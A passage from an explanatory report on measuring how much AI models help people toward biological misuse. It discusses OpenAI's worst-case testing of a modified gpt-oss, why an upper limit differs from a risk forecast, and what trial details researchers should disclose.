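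On OpenAI's own biology tests, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than the company's o3 model on one test and lower on the others. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models. They did not train the competing models in the same way, so gpt-oss probably added less than the comparison suggests.

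According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model did not reach the "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI places a model at that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. No novices took part in these tests, so the advisers had to assume that a model with these benchmark scores could not give them that much help.

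That assumption is more plausible for a modified model than for an ordinary one, because a novice probably lacks the expertise it took to assemble the training data. But the limit applies only to the methods OpenAI tried, and better tools could raise it. Outsiders also have a reason to repeat the work, because OpenAI was testing a model it wanted to release.

### When an upper limit misleads

If no real person could come close to the upper limit, a government that treats it as a forecast may impose very burdensome restrictions that prevent very little harm. Researchers like Constantinides and Quick would bear some of that burden. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises testers not to overestimate risks from weaknesses that nobody is likely to exploit.

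This objection is right about how to use the upper limit, but it is not a reason to stop estimating it. A low limit is strong reassurance if the testers were at least as capable as the adversary, whereas a high one shows only that someone with enough skill and money might get that much help. A large gain among ordinary participants using the public product shows a real danger, because they got the help despite the safeguards. If they gain little, more skilled people might still gain a lot.

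McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers state in advance whether a test could rule a dangerous capability in or out, and which score would do so. They wrote this for benchmarks, but the same practice would prevent many misreadings of uplift trials.

Neither figure is an estimate of risk. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of potential attackers, their likelihood of pursuing harm and their chances of success in real conditions. Imagine 1,000 unskilled people whose chance of completing some harmful task rises by 2 percentage points with AI, and five skilled people whose chance rises by 40. The expected number of additional successes is

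1,000 × 0.02 = 20 among the unskilled, and 5 × 0.40 = 2 among the skilled.

In this example, a policy based only on the 40 points would focus on the smaller group. That could still be correct if the skilled people could do much more damage, but the uplift figures alone are not enough to determine whether it is.

Righetti also sees value in trials with ordinary participants. He thinks the Active Site result made the risk look lower than benchmarks had implied, and reports that several people lowered their risk estimates. But he argues that a trial should not be the only basis for policy if it may underestimate what people could eventually do. He proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, with developers relying on benchmarks in between.

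As Righetti acknowledges, his proposal works only if a developer can tighten safeguards or reverse a release when a trial finds a problem. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so worst-case testing before release deserves more weight for these models, even if few people could reach the limit it finds.

### What researchers need to disclose

A reader can tell which of these questions a trial addressed only if the researchers describe the setup in some detail.

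| What to disclose | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The attacker the participants represent | Whether the trial concerns typical users or skilled ones |
| Exact model versions and any changes during the trial | Which model the result applies to |
| Refusal training and classifiers, each separately, with the number of blocked requests | Whether a small effect could be due to safeguards |
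| Tools, documents and interface for each arm | How much of the uplift came from extra material |
| Content and length of AI training, and who took it | Whether the uplift includes the effect of a course |
| Time allowed, time used and payment | How hurried or motivated participants were |
| AI experience, how researchers measured it, and results by level | Whether skilled users gained more than the average |
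| Scores for every arm with margins of error, and the smallest effect the trial could detect | Whether "no significant uplift" rules out a worrying effect |
| The standalone model score, with its tools and settings | Whether participants missed help that the model could give |

Developers have often left out such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found that the whole industry needed to be more open about elicitation conditions, among other things. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used the EU code's elicitation requirement to compare eight developers, but outsiders can check only what developers choose to report.

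Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some information, since a full account of how to get the most from a model could help attackers. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum recommends publishing which models a team tested and how much biology expertise and AI experience participants had. It recommends sharing the details of elicitation techniques and the full methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks. Many of the experts it consulted wanted elicitation details to be public, but the group did not reach a consensus.

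Most of the details in the table, such as the fact that participants had 16 hours or that half of them used AI every day, would not help an attacker misuse a model. For the elicitation techniques, the Frontier Model Forum suggests it may be appropriate to publish how many hours the team spent and the general kinds of tools it used. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving any sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement alongside the results.
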